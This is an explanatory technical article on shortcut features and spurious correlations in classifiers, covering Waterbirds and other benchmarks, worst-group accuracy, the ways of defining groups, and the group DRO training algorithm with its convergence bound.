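# Training against shortcut features: worst-group loss minimisation and error correction on hard subgroups

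## Shortcut features, groups and worst-group error

A shortcut feature is an input feature that predicts the label for most training examples but not for all the cases a model must handle. A classifier that relies on one can score well on average and still fail wherever the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Much of the research on this problem uses Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) from landbirds. The team cut each bird out of an existing photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. They put 95% of the training waterbirds on water and 95% of the training landbirds on land.

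The resulting training set has 4,795 images in four very unequal groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) swap land and water for both the birds and the backgrounds, so the 3,498 images appear as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water. But the original paper names waterbirds on land as the smallest group. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) also puts waterbirds at 23% of the training images, which fits the 1,113 waterbirds in the counts above and not the 3,682 under the swapped labels.

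A rule that looks only at the background, labelling any bird on water a waterbird and any bird on land a landbird, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images (95.0%) and wrong on the other 240. The table compares this rule with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the period, which Liu and colleagues trained in the ordinary way and measured on test images.

| Group | Training images | Share | Background-only rule | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
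|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 72.6% |
| Average, weighted by share | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% | 97.3% |

The network does much better than the background-only rule on the two small groups, so it must use the bird to some extent. It still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images in those groups, which the average accuracy of 97.3% does not show.

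In this example, the background type is the spurious attribute, the labelled property that provides the shortcut. A group is one combination of label and spurious attribute. In majority groups, the shortcut gives the right label (landbirds on land, waterbirds on water), and in minority groups it gives the wrong one. The bird itself is the core feature, which is relevant to the label in every group.

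Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the developer wants. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird the shortcut. The survey also distinguishes two sources of these correlations. Some exist in the world, as with waterbirds, which spend more time near water. Others come from how the data was collected, as would be the case if a photographer's signature happened to appear only on the waterbird pictures. A model can exploit either kind, and developers can't distinguish them from the training labels.

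### Average loss and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;\, x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an input, y its label, and ℓ a loss, usually one that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. Every example has weight 1/n, so a group's total weight is proportional to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the weight. Going from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right would raise average training accuracy by 1.2 points, and a slight drop in accuracy on landbirds in forests could cancel this gain.

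This objective does not measure why a model makes a prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes a car classifier that can use the body of the car or the highway behind it. Ordinary training does not prevent the classifier from using the highway alone, and its test accuracy will look fine as long as the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs.

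The usual remedy on the measurement side is to score each group separately and report the lowest score. Write g = (y, a) for the group with label y and attribute value a, so that two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. For a model f the worst-group accuracy is

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g} \; \Pr\left[\, f(x) = y \;\middle|\; g \,\right]$$

Worst-group error is the highest error rate of any group, or one minus the worst-group accuracy. In the table above, worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background-only rule and 72.6% for the network. The evaluator needs each test example's group to compute these figures, but the model does not receive it.

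Average accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on average accuracy however the group proportions shift after training, provided that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. It does not bound accuracy on a group that nobody defined.

Worst-group error is also hard to estimate when groups are small, so Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set, rather than keeping the training proportions. They compute "average accuracy" by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Without this weighting, the background-only rule would score 50% on the test set.

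### Why the most accurate rule can be the wrong one

It is tempting to regard reliance on a shortcut as a training failure that more data or better optimisation would cure. A small calculation shows otherwise. Suppose that two labels are equally common and that the model sees two cues. The core cue indicates the right label 90% of the time, the shortcut 95% of the time, and given the label their errors are independent. Four things can happen:

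- both cues are right, with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%;
- only the shortcut is right, 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%;
- only the core cue is right, 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%;
- both are wrong, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

The cues disagree in 14% of cases, and in those the shortcut is right about twice as often as the core cue (9.5% of all cases against 4.5%). The rule with the highest average accuracy therefore follows the shortcut in every disagreement, which means it ignores the core cue. It scores 95% on average, with 100% in the majority groups and 0% in the minority groups. A rule that follows the core cue scores 90% on average and, because the core cue's errors do not depend on the shortcut, 90% in each group. Following the core cue instead of the shortcut lowers average accuracy by 5 points and raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 90%.

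Even with unlimited examples in the same proportions and a perfect optimiser, ERM would still settle on the shortcut, because the shortcut rule minimises average loss. Whether that rule is useful depends on the proportions at deployment. It is right only as often as the shortcut is, so it beats the core rule only while minority cases stay below 10% of the total. At an even split, it scores 50% while the core rule still scores 90%.

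Adding a second core cue brings the example closer to real data. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of its label by 19, and a core cue that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9. The shortcut therefore outweighs a single core cue whenever they disagree, but two independent core cues that agree multiply the odds by 81 and outweigh the shortcut. Real birds have several core cues, such as bills, feet and plumage, which may be part of the reason that trained networks do better than 0% on the minority groups.

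The other change is to make one label more common than the other. If landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, as in Waterbirds, the rule with the best average accuracy on the original two cues answers "landbird" unless both cues point to waterbird. Its average accuracy is about 96%. Accuracy is now 90% for landbirds on water but still 0% for waterbirds on land. Accuracy is lowest for a group when its label is rare and the shortcut also points to the other label.

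In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) ran a simulation with much the same structure. They generated 3,000 training points, 90% of which had a spurious attribute that matched the label. Each point had a block of core features that encoded the label and a block of shortcut features that encoded the attribute. The core block was so noisy that even an ideal classifier using it alone would be right only about 84% of the time, going by the noise levels they give, whereas the shortcut block revealed the attribute almost perfectly. Models trained by ERM reached an average test error as low as 9.0%, but their worst-group error stayed above 48% at every model size they tried.

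In both the simulation and the two-cue example, the shortcut is the better predictor. But according to the 2020 paper, a network may rely on a shortcut even when the core feature is more accurate, because the core feature is more complex. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a case where the two cues are equally accurate. They trained small networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. The bottom half always matched the label. When the top half always matched it too, worst-group accuracy was 0% on test images where the digit did not match the label. The networks had learned to use the digit, and nothing in the training data penalised this.

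However, a network that relies on a shortcut can still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's accuracy rose to 93.7%. It could recognise the birds well, but on ordinary images the background often led it to the wrong prediction.

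Baseline figures like 73.8% vary between papers. For ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in 2019, Liu and colleagues 72.6%, and Idrissi and colleagues 85.5%. The teams trained for different lengths of time and chose their settings differently. How much a new method appears to improve on ordinary training therefore depends on which baseline it is compared with.

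### Three more datasets

Most of the founding experiments use three other datasets alongside Waterbirds.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, the spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", words that crowdworkers often used when writing contradictions. The smallest of the six groups, pairs whose second sentence contains one of these words but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

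CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. The group sizes depend on how the comments are divided. Idrissi and colleagues use a single attribute, any identity or none, and their smallest group has 12,731 of 269,038 comments. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses eight identities, and its smallest group has 1,003 of 148,304 training comments. For evaluation, Liu and colleagues pair each of eight identities with each label, which gives 16 groups that overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

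Liu and colleagues trained ordinary models on all four datasets, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a text model from 2018, for language tasks. Both are far smaller than the models widely used in 2026.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | blond men |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | neutral pairs with a negation word |
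| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | toxic comments that mention Christians |

All four cases show a gap between average and worst-group error, but they differ more than the shared terminology suggests. Waterbirds is the only one where the spurious attribute is nearly enough to classify the examples. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone, which is right 85% of the time. Non-blond women are a minority group by the definition above, since the shortcut links women with blond hair, but they are the largest group in the dataset. In MultiNLI, the negation words appear in only 7% of the pairs, though 76% of those pairs are contradictions. The smallest MultiNLI group, with 1,521 pairs, is not the worst one, and the network classified 80.4% of it correctly.

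CivilComments fits the pattern least well. In the breakdown by Liu and colleagues, accuracy ranges from 57.4% to 74.6% on the toxic groups and from 74.6% to 96.3% on the non-toxic groups. If the network simply treated identity mentions as a sign of toxicity, its errors should instead be concentrated on harmless comments that mention an identity. Toxic comments make up about 11% of the coarse version of the data, so the rarity of the label probably explains much of the failure.

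Two training methods address the gap. If developers know which group each training example belongs to, they can use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the model to reduce the loss of the group with the highest current loss instead of the overall average loss. If they lack those labels, they can train a deliberately limited model first, collect the examples it gets wrong (the error set), and train again with more weight on those examples. Liu and colleagues build the error set once and keep it fixed.

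## Deciding which groups to protect

Group DRO lowers loss only on the groups its users define. When a model does badly on some subset of the data, developers therefore need to find out whether a shortcut is the cause and, if so, divide the training data into groups that expose it.

### Four causes of a poor subgroup result

Yang and colleagues use the term subpopulation shift for any change in group proportions between training and deployment, and they distinguish four basic types. They treat an input x as a set of core features plus an attribute a, and rewrite the probability of a label y with Bayes' rule:

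$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which they assume stays the same after training. The second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. The four types are:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute value is much more common with one label than overall, but only in the training data. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds and 26% of all birds are on water. Leaving the core features aside, a water background therefore multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by 3.7.
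- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others within the same label. If only 1% of the photographs of each species showed it at night, darkness would not favour either label, but the model would have few examples of birds in the dark.
- Class imbalance: one label is much rarer than another, which makes the model less inclined to predict it.
- Attribute generalisation: an attribute value appears after training but never in the training data.

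A table of accuracy by label and attribute helps to distinguish a shortcut from attribute imbalance and class imbalance. With a shortcut, the attribute value that lowers accuracy on one label raises it on the other. The ordinary ResNet-50 on Waterbirds fits this pattern, since a water background lowers its accuracy on landbirds and raises it on waterbirds. With attribute imbalance, the rare value should lower accuracy on every label. With class imbalance, the rare label should have low accuracy whatever the attribute, which is closer to what happens in CivilComments. These patterns don't prove the cause, because the examples in one group may simply be harder.

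A more direct test is to edit only the suspected shortcut and see whether the model's output changes, as when the Waterbirds backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) makes the comparison statistical. It measures how far an edit moves the model's logit margin (the gap between its scores for the two labels) and compares this with the shift caused by edits that should not matter, such as flips and crops. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, the method flagged both the background and the watermark.

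Alavi's experiments also show two ways such a test can go wrong. The first is counting changed predictions instead of measuring the margin. When a network had eight redundant shortcuts, editing one rarely changed a prediction because the other seven outweighed it. Counting detected no shortcut in three of five runs, while the margin test detected all eight. The second is comparing with edits that are too mild. When the comparison was a simple pixel change, the test misidentified 10 of 30 irrelevant edits as shortcuts. It misidentified none when the comparison was an edit of the same kind, such as swapping one land background for another.

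### Which shifts existing methods correct

Yang and colleagues ran 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, training over 10,000 models in total. For each algorithm they tried 16 random settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. Their main results are for the hardest case, where neither the training data nor the validation data has attribute labels. They report consistent gains over ERM for spurious correlations and class imbalance, little improvement for attribute imbalance, and none for attribute generalisation.

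The table gives their worst-group accuracies for ERM and for the best of the 16 alternatives they list in this setting. Picking the best of 16 test scores exaggerates the gains, especially the small ones.

| Dataset | Shift types present | ERM | Best alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 75.8% | 34.1 |
| Waterbirds | spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 89.0% | 19.9 |
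| CelebA | spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 74.1% | 16.5 |
| CXRMultisite | spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 50.1% | 61.8% | 11.7 |
| CivilComments | attribute and class imbalance | 63.2% | 68.6% | 5.4 |
| Living17 | attribute generalisation | 27.7% | 33.1% | 5.4 |
| MIMICNotes | class imbalance | 80.4% | 84.0% | 3.6 |
| MetaShift | spurious correlation | 82.1% | 85.1% | 3.0 |
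| NICO++ | attribute and class imbalance, attribute generalisation | 35.0% | 38.0% | 3.0 |
| ImageNetBG | attribute generalisation | 76.8% | 78.2% | 1.4 |
| MultiNLI | attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 66.8% | 0.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.7% | 0.1 |

The four largest gains are all on datasets with class imbalance. The gain on MetaShift, the only dataset where a spurious correlation is the sole problem, is 3 points, which is smaller than the gain on Living17, where the test attributes don't appear in training. So the benchmark doesn't show clearly how much these methods help against a shortcut when the classes are balanced.

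A second experiment suggests why the types respond differently. Yang and colleagues balanced the training data either while the network learned its features or while it fitted its final classifier. Balancing the data for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, but had no effect under attribute imbalance. Balancing it for feature learning helped only under attribute imbalance, by 1.1 points. Neither helped with unseen attributes. Ordinary training often seems to learn adequate features under spurious correlations and class imbalance but combine them badly, whereas a rare attribute value seems to leave the features themselves weak. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, a 2025 paper that adopts the same four types, proposes an ensemble whose members learn different decision boundaries,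 without using subgroup labels.

The poor results on attribute imbalance are also partly due to the missing labels. Without them, a method that balances groups can only balance classes, which leaves attribute proportions within each class unchanged. On MultiNLI, no method in the table's setting beat ERM by more than 0.4 points. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) reports 77.5% for group DRO with group labels for the training data, against 66.4% for ERM.

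MultiNLI also shows that the classification can miss a strong shortcut if it applies to few examples. Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the normalised mutual information between attribute A and label Y, which is 2I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)), where I is mutual information and H is entropy. It equals 1 when each determines the other. The group counts give about 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI, so MultiNLI does not count as a case of spurious correlation. Yet most MultiNLI pairs with a negation word are contradictions, and the figure is low because such pairs are rare.

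### When the groups miss the shortcut

Group labels help only if the groups separate examples that follow the shortcut from those that contradict it. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) calls a partition clean if each group holds one combination of label and spurious attribute. It calls a partition imperfect if groups mix several combinations in a way that no reweighting of whole groups can remove the correlation.

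They illustrate this with a binary attribute S, a binary label Y and two groups of equal size. In group 1, S = 1 always comes with Y = 1, while S = 0 comes with either label equally often. In group 2, S = 0 always comes with Y = 0, while S = 1 comes with either label equally often. Suppose both values of S are equally common in each group, and give group 1 a weight of w and group 2 a weight of 1 − w. Then

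$$P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}1) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{w}{2}, \qquad P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}0) = \tfrac{w}{2}$$

The difference is one half for every w. Raising the weight of group 2 emphasises the examples that contradict "S = 1 means Y = 1", but it equally emphasises examples that support "S = 0 means Y = 0".

Zhou and colleagues then trained on imperfect partitions of three datasets and measured accuracy on the clean groups, using ResNet-18 for images and RoBERTa for text. They designed the CelebA and MultiNLI partitions to cause conflicts. The third dataset consists of tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. They partitioned it as a real project might, into four groups by the dialect that a classifier predicted.

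| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | Group-conditional DRO, imperfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With imperfect groups, group DRO did about as well as ordinary training because changing the weight of a whole dialect group doesn't change the share of its tweets that are abusive. That share is about 60% in the African American English group and 18% in the White-aligned group, so dialect remains a useful cue for the label. Grouping tweets by both dialect and label gives 16 groups, and reweighting those can remove the correlation between dialect and label.

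The last column is the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, group-conditional DRO. It gives every example two weights, one for its group and one for the example itself within the group. At intervals, the algorithm sorts each group by loss and raises the weight of the examples with the highest losses. In a group of size n out of N examples, the share that gets the higher weight is roughly

$$\beta \cdot \frac{N-n}{N-\beta n}$$

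where β is a setting between 0 and 1. Larger groups have a smaller share. On CelebA, with β = 0.1, the shares are about 3.4% of the larger group and 7.1% of the smaller one. Blond men make up 2.7% of the smaller group, so all of them can receive extra weight if their losses are high enough.

Zhou and colleagues also tried forming the groups by clustering the tweets automatically. Group-conditional DRO reached 45.1%, compared with 34.3% for ERM and 32.8% for group DRO, although its standard deviation between runs was 6.8 points. They chose settings by accuracy on the clean groups of the validation data, so someone still had to know the right groups in that data.

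It can be better to define training groups by the cause of a performance gap than by the attribute on which the gap appears. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports an experiment in which accuracy differed across an attribute S because of a spurious correlation between the label and another attribute A. Training on groups defined by both A and the label gave much better worst-group accuracy across S than training on groups defined by S. Suppose a diagnostic model relies on a scanner's markings, and this causes more errors for older patients. Grouping by age would give older patients more weight but might not make the markings less predictive of the diagnosis.

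If there are several shortcuts, the groups need to cover all of them. With two labels and two binary shortcuts, a clean partition has eight groups. Alavi trained on his watermark version of Waterbirds with randomised backgrounds, which removed the background shortcut but not the watermark. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark pointed to the wrong label, because the background no longer helped to counteract the watermark. Randomising both brought worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

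### Uncertain and overlapping membership

Some examples do not belong clearly to one group. A Waterbirds image may show both shore and sea, and the group labels may come from an imperfect classifier. Ghosal and Li replace the single group label with probabilities. Let q be the estimated probability that example i belongs to group g. Leaving out an adjustment for group size, their objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; \frac{\sum_i q_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i q_{ig}}$$

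A landbird whose background is 60% likely to be water contributes 0.6 of its loss to the group of landbirds on water and 0.4 to the group of landbirds on land. It contributes nothing to the waterbird groups, because its label is known. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is the same as in ordinary group DRO.

To obtain the probabilities, they trained a classifier for the spurious attribute on a small set with group labels. When this set was 5% of the validation data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.2% with probabilities and 87.5% with the classifier's single best guess. On CelebA, it was 89.4% and 87.5%. Across the combinations of dataset and labelling method they tested, using probabilities improved worst-group accuracy by 0 to 3 points. This gain is modest, and the small number of labels the attribute classifier needed may be the more useful result, since group DRO with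 labels for the whole training set reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA.

Probabilities that sum to one can express uncertainty about which group an example belongs to, but not full membership in several groups at once. A CivilComments comment that mentions both Muslims and women belongs fully to two identity groups, so the dataset's 16 groups overlap. Using every combination of the eight identities and the toxicity label would remove the overlap, but it would create 2⁸ × 2 = 512 groups, many of them likely to be tiny or empty. Ghosal and Li instead combine the label with a single attribute, whether the comment mentions any identity, which gives four groups.

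Merging groups makes training practical but loses detail. A single score for all toxic comments that mention an identity would hide how ordinary BERT's accuracy differed between identities. Developers can train on the four merged groups and still report accuracy on the original 16, since overlap between groups isn't a problem in evaluation.

### Groups with no training examples

Reweighting also requires training examples from the minority groups. In Waterbirds-100%, every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, so the two minority groups appear only in the test set. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on this version and the usual one, using a ResNet-50, in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. In the table, DFR is a form of last-layer retraining, and Just Train Twice is the two-stage method that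 upweights a first model's errors. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Usual Waterbirds | Waterbirds-100% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Superclass guidance | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| ERM on birds without backgrounds | 85.6% | 83.0% |

In Waterbirds-100%, the two remaining groups are the same as the two labels, so group labels add no information. A rule that uses only the background makes no errors in either group. The superclass method uses outside information, namely the word "bird" and CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to locate the part of the image that shows a bird. It then separates the features of that region from the rest and predicts only from the region's features.

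Some groups can also have almost no training images when there are several shortcuts. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 8,000 images with four artificial shortcuts, each of which matched the correct label in 95% of images. If the shortcuts' errors are independent, the expected number of training images on which all four are wrong is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05. Group DRO reached 34.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 70.9% for training on images in which all four shortcuts had random values.

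Editing can therefore supply the missing cases, but the quality of the edits matters. On the usual version of Waterbirds, exact background swaps raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 94.0%, while edits from a generative model raised it to 80.0%. Edits that change the core feature do harm. In the watermark version, Alavi included an edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with an audit to reject such edits and 85.6% without one.

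### Why the data alone cannot identify the shortcut

In Waterbirds-100%, switching the task from birds to habitats would swap the core feature and the shortcut without changing a single image or label value. The problem is not limited to datasets with empty groups. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two cues, one that matches the label 75% of the time and one that matches it 85% of the time, with independent errors given the label. At least two processes could have produced such data:

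- The 75% cue determines the label, with some noise. The other cue follows from the label and matches it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- The 85% cue determines the label, with some noise. The other cue follows from the label and matches it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

When the halves are pooled, both processes give identical frequencies: both cues are right in 63.75% of cases, only the stronger in 21.25%, only the weaker in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. No algorithm that uses only inputs and labels can distinguish the two processes, however much data it has. But the stable cue, which will still work when conditions change, is the weaker one in the first process and the stronger one in the second. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative exists for a broad class of data-generating processes.

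Both cases used handwritten digits, with shape as the weaker cue and colour as the stronger one. In the test data, the unstable cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows which half each example is from | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
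| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failure gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong, and environment inference uses a first model to infer how the data are divided. Each method without extra information failed badly in one of the two cases. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every part of the data, worked in both because it was given the true division.

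Alavi gives a sharper version for one core cue and one shortcut. Swapping the roles of the two cues doesn't change which inputs they disagree on, but it reverses the correct answer for each of those inputs. A classifier's accuracies on them under the two interpretations must therefore add up to 100%. For example, a classifier that scores 90% when the background is treated as the shortcut scores 10% when the bird is.

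Methods that infer groups from a first model's errors must assume that this model relied on the shortcut. Without that assumption, the information needed to identify the groups has to come from outside the inputs and labels, such as from the time or place of collection, edits known to preserve the label, or a person who knows what the label is supposed to mean.

### Drawing up the groups

A workable order is the following.

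1. State which features should decide the label, with the help of someone who knows the task.
2. List the attributes that might carry a shortcut, including the site, date and equipment of data collection. Check how well each predicts the label in different parts of the data, and treat large changes as a warning.
3. Tabulate accuracy and the number of examples for each combination of label and attribute. Where the pattern suggests a shortcut, confirm it with edits if the data allow them.
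4. Define the training groups by crossing the label with every confirmed shortcut. Merge attribute values where groups would be too small, and use probabilities where membership is uncertain.
5. Collect or create examples for combinations that are empty or nearly so, and check a sample of any edited examples by hand.
6. Keep a separate, finer list of groups for evaluation, including any population whose results matter in their own right.

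## Minimising the worst-group loss when groups are labelled

When every training example has a group label, developers can use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the largest group loss instead of the average loss. Group DRO belongs to the DRO family of methods, which train a model for the worst case in a chosen set of test distributions.

### From every mixture of groups to the worst group

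Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, and let there be m groups. After training, the groups may appear in any proportions q₁, …, q_m, none of them negative and all summing to 1. These lists of proportions form the probability simplex, written Δ_m. A model that is robust to all of them minimises its loss on the worst mixture:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

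There are infinitely many mixtures, but only m of them matter. For a fixed model, the sum is a linear function of q, and a linear function on the simplex peaks at a vertex, where one group has all the weight. As with accuracy, no mixture can do worse than its worst group. The objective is therefore the same as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose a Waterbirds model has a loss of 0.05 on landbirds on land, 0.7 on landbirds on water, 1.5 on waterbirds on land and 0.2 on waterbirds on water. Its average loss is 0.12 when the groups are weighted by their training proportions. With other proportions the average could rise as high as 1.5, which is the loss on a test set that contains only waterbirds on land. Group DRO tries to reduce this worst-group loss, whereas ERM tries to reduce the average over the training proportions.

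The objective accounts for changes in the proportions of the groups, but not for changes within a group. Improving a group that is not the worst does not lower it. In practice, L_g is an average over training examples, so a network that memorises those examples can drive every group loss towards zero and still fail on new ones. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation.

### The training algorithm

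Computing every group loss before each update would take a pass through the whole dataset. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this with an online algorithm that keeps a weight q_g for each group alongside the model parameters. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group g at random, with every group equally likely, and then draw a training example (x, y) from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on the example and raise the group's weight exponentially: q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q · ℓ(θ; x, y)), where η_q is a step size.
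3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ(θ; x, y).

The algorithm is a two-player game that updates the group weights q to increase the weighted loss and the model parameters to reduce it. Multiplying each weight by an exponential keeps it positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one.

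The effect is easier to see in a batch form, which updates all the weights at once from the group losses. The table applies one such update to the losses above, with a step size of 0.5 and all four weights starting at 0.25. Because the starting weights are equal, each new weight is its factor in the third column divided by 5.667, the sum of the four factors.

| Group | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight | Weight in ERM |
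|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.05 | 1.025 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.7 | 1.419 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 2.117 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 1.105 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

After one update, waterbirds on land have 37% of the weight, about 32 times their share of the training data. If the losses never changed, their weight would reach 98% after ten updates. In real training, the extra weight lowers the group's loss, and its weight then grows more slowly than that of any group with a higher loss.

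The weights also depend on earlier losses. If all groups start with equal weights, the ratio between two groups' weights after any number of batch updates is the exponential of the step size η_q times the difference between their summed losses. A group that was hard early in training therefore keeps a high weight for some time after its loss has fallen. A very small step size keeps the weights close to equal, while a very large one puts almost all the weight on a single group.

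In their experiments, Sagawa and colleagues used minibatches with momentum instead of single examples. For the same number of passes through the data, group DRO took less than 5% longer than ordinary training, because computing the loss and its gradient takes up nearly all the time in both.

### What the convergence bound guarantees

Sagawa and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the algorithm can be from the best possible worst-group loss. Let θ̄ be the average of the parameters over T steps, and define the error as

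$$\varepsilon_T = \max_{g} L_g(\bar{\theta}) \; - \; \min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

Then the expected error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m \sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}}$$

Here B_Θ limits the length of the parameter vector, B_∇ limits how steeply the loss changes with the parameters, and B_ℓ is the largest possible loss. The proof requires the loss to be a convex function of the parameters, meaning the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Logistic regression on fixed features meets this condition.

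The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The number of groups has a larger effect. If all three limits equal 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 153,000 steps with four groups and about 7.6 billion with the 512 groups of a full CivilComments partition.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and training can do much better. Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to train a ResNet-50 on CelebA with 64 groups, formed from the label and five attributes (lipstick, eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face) but not gender, the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy on the usual four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO trained on those four groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty on large parameters. Even with 16 times as many groups and only a proxy for the spurious attribute, group DRO far outperformed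 ERM.

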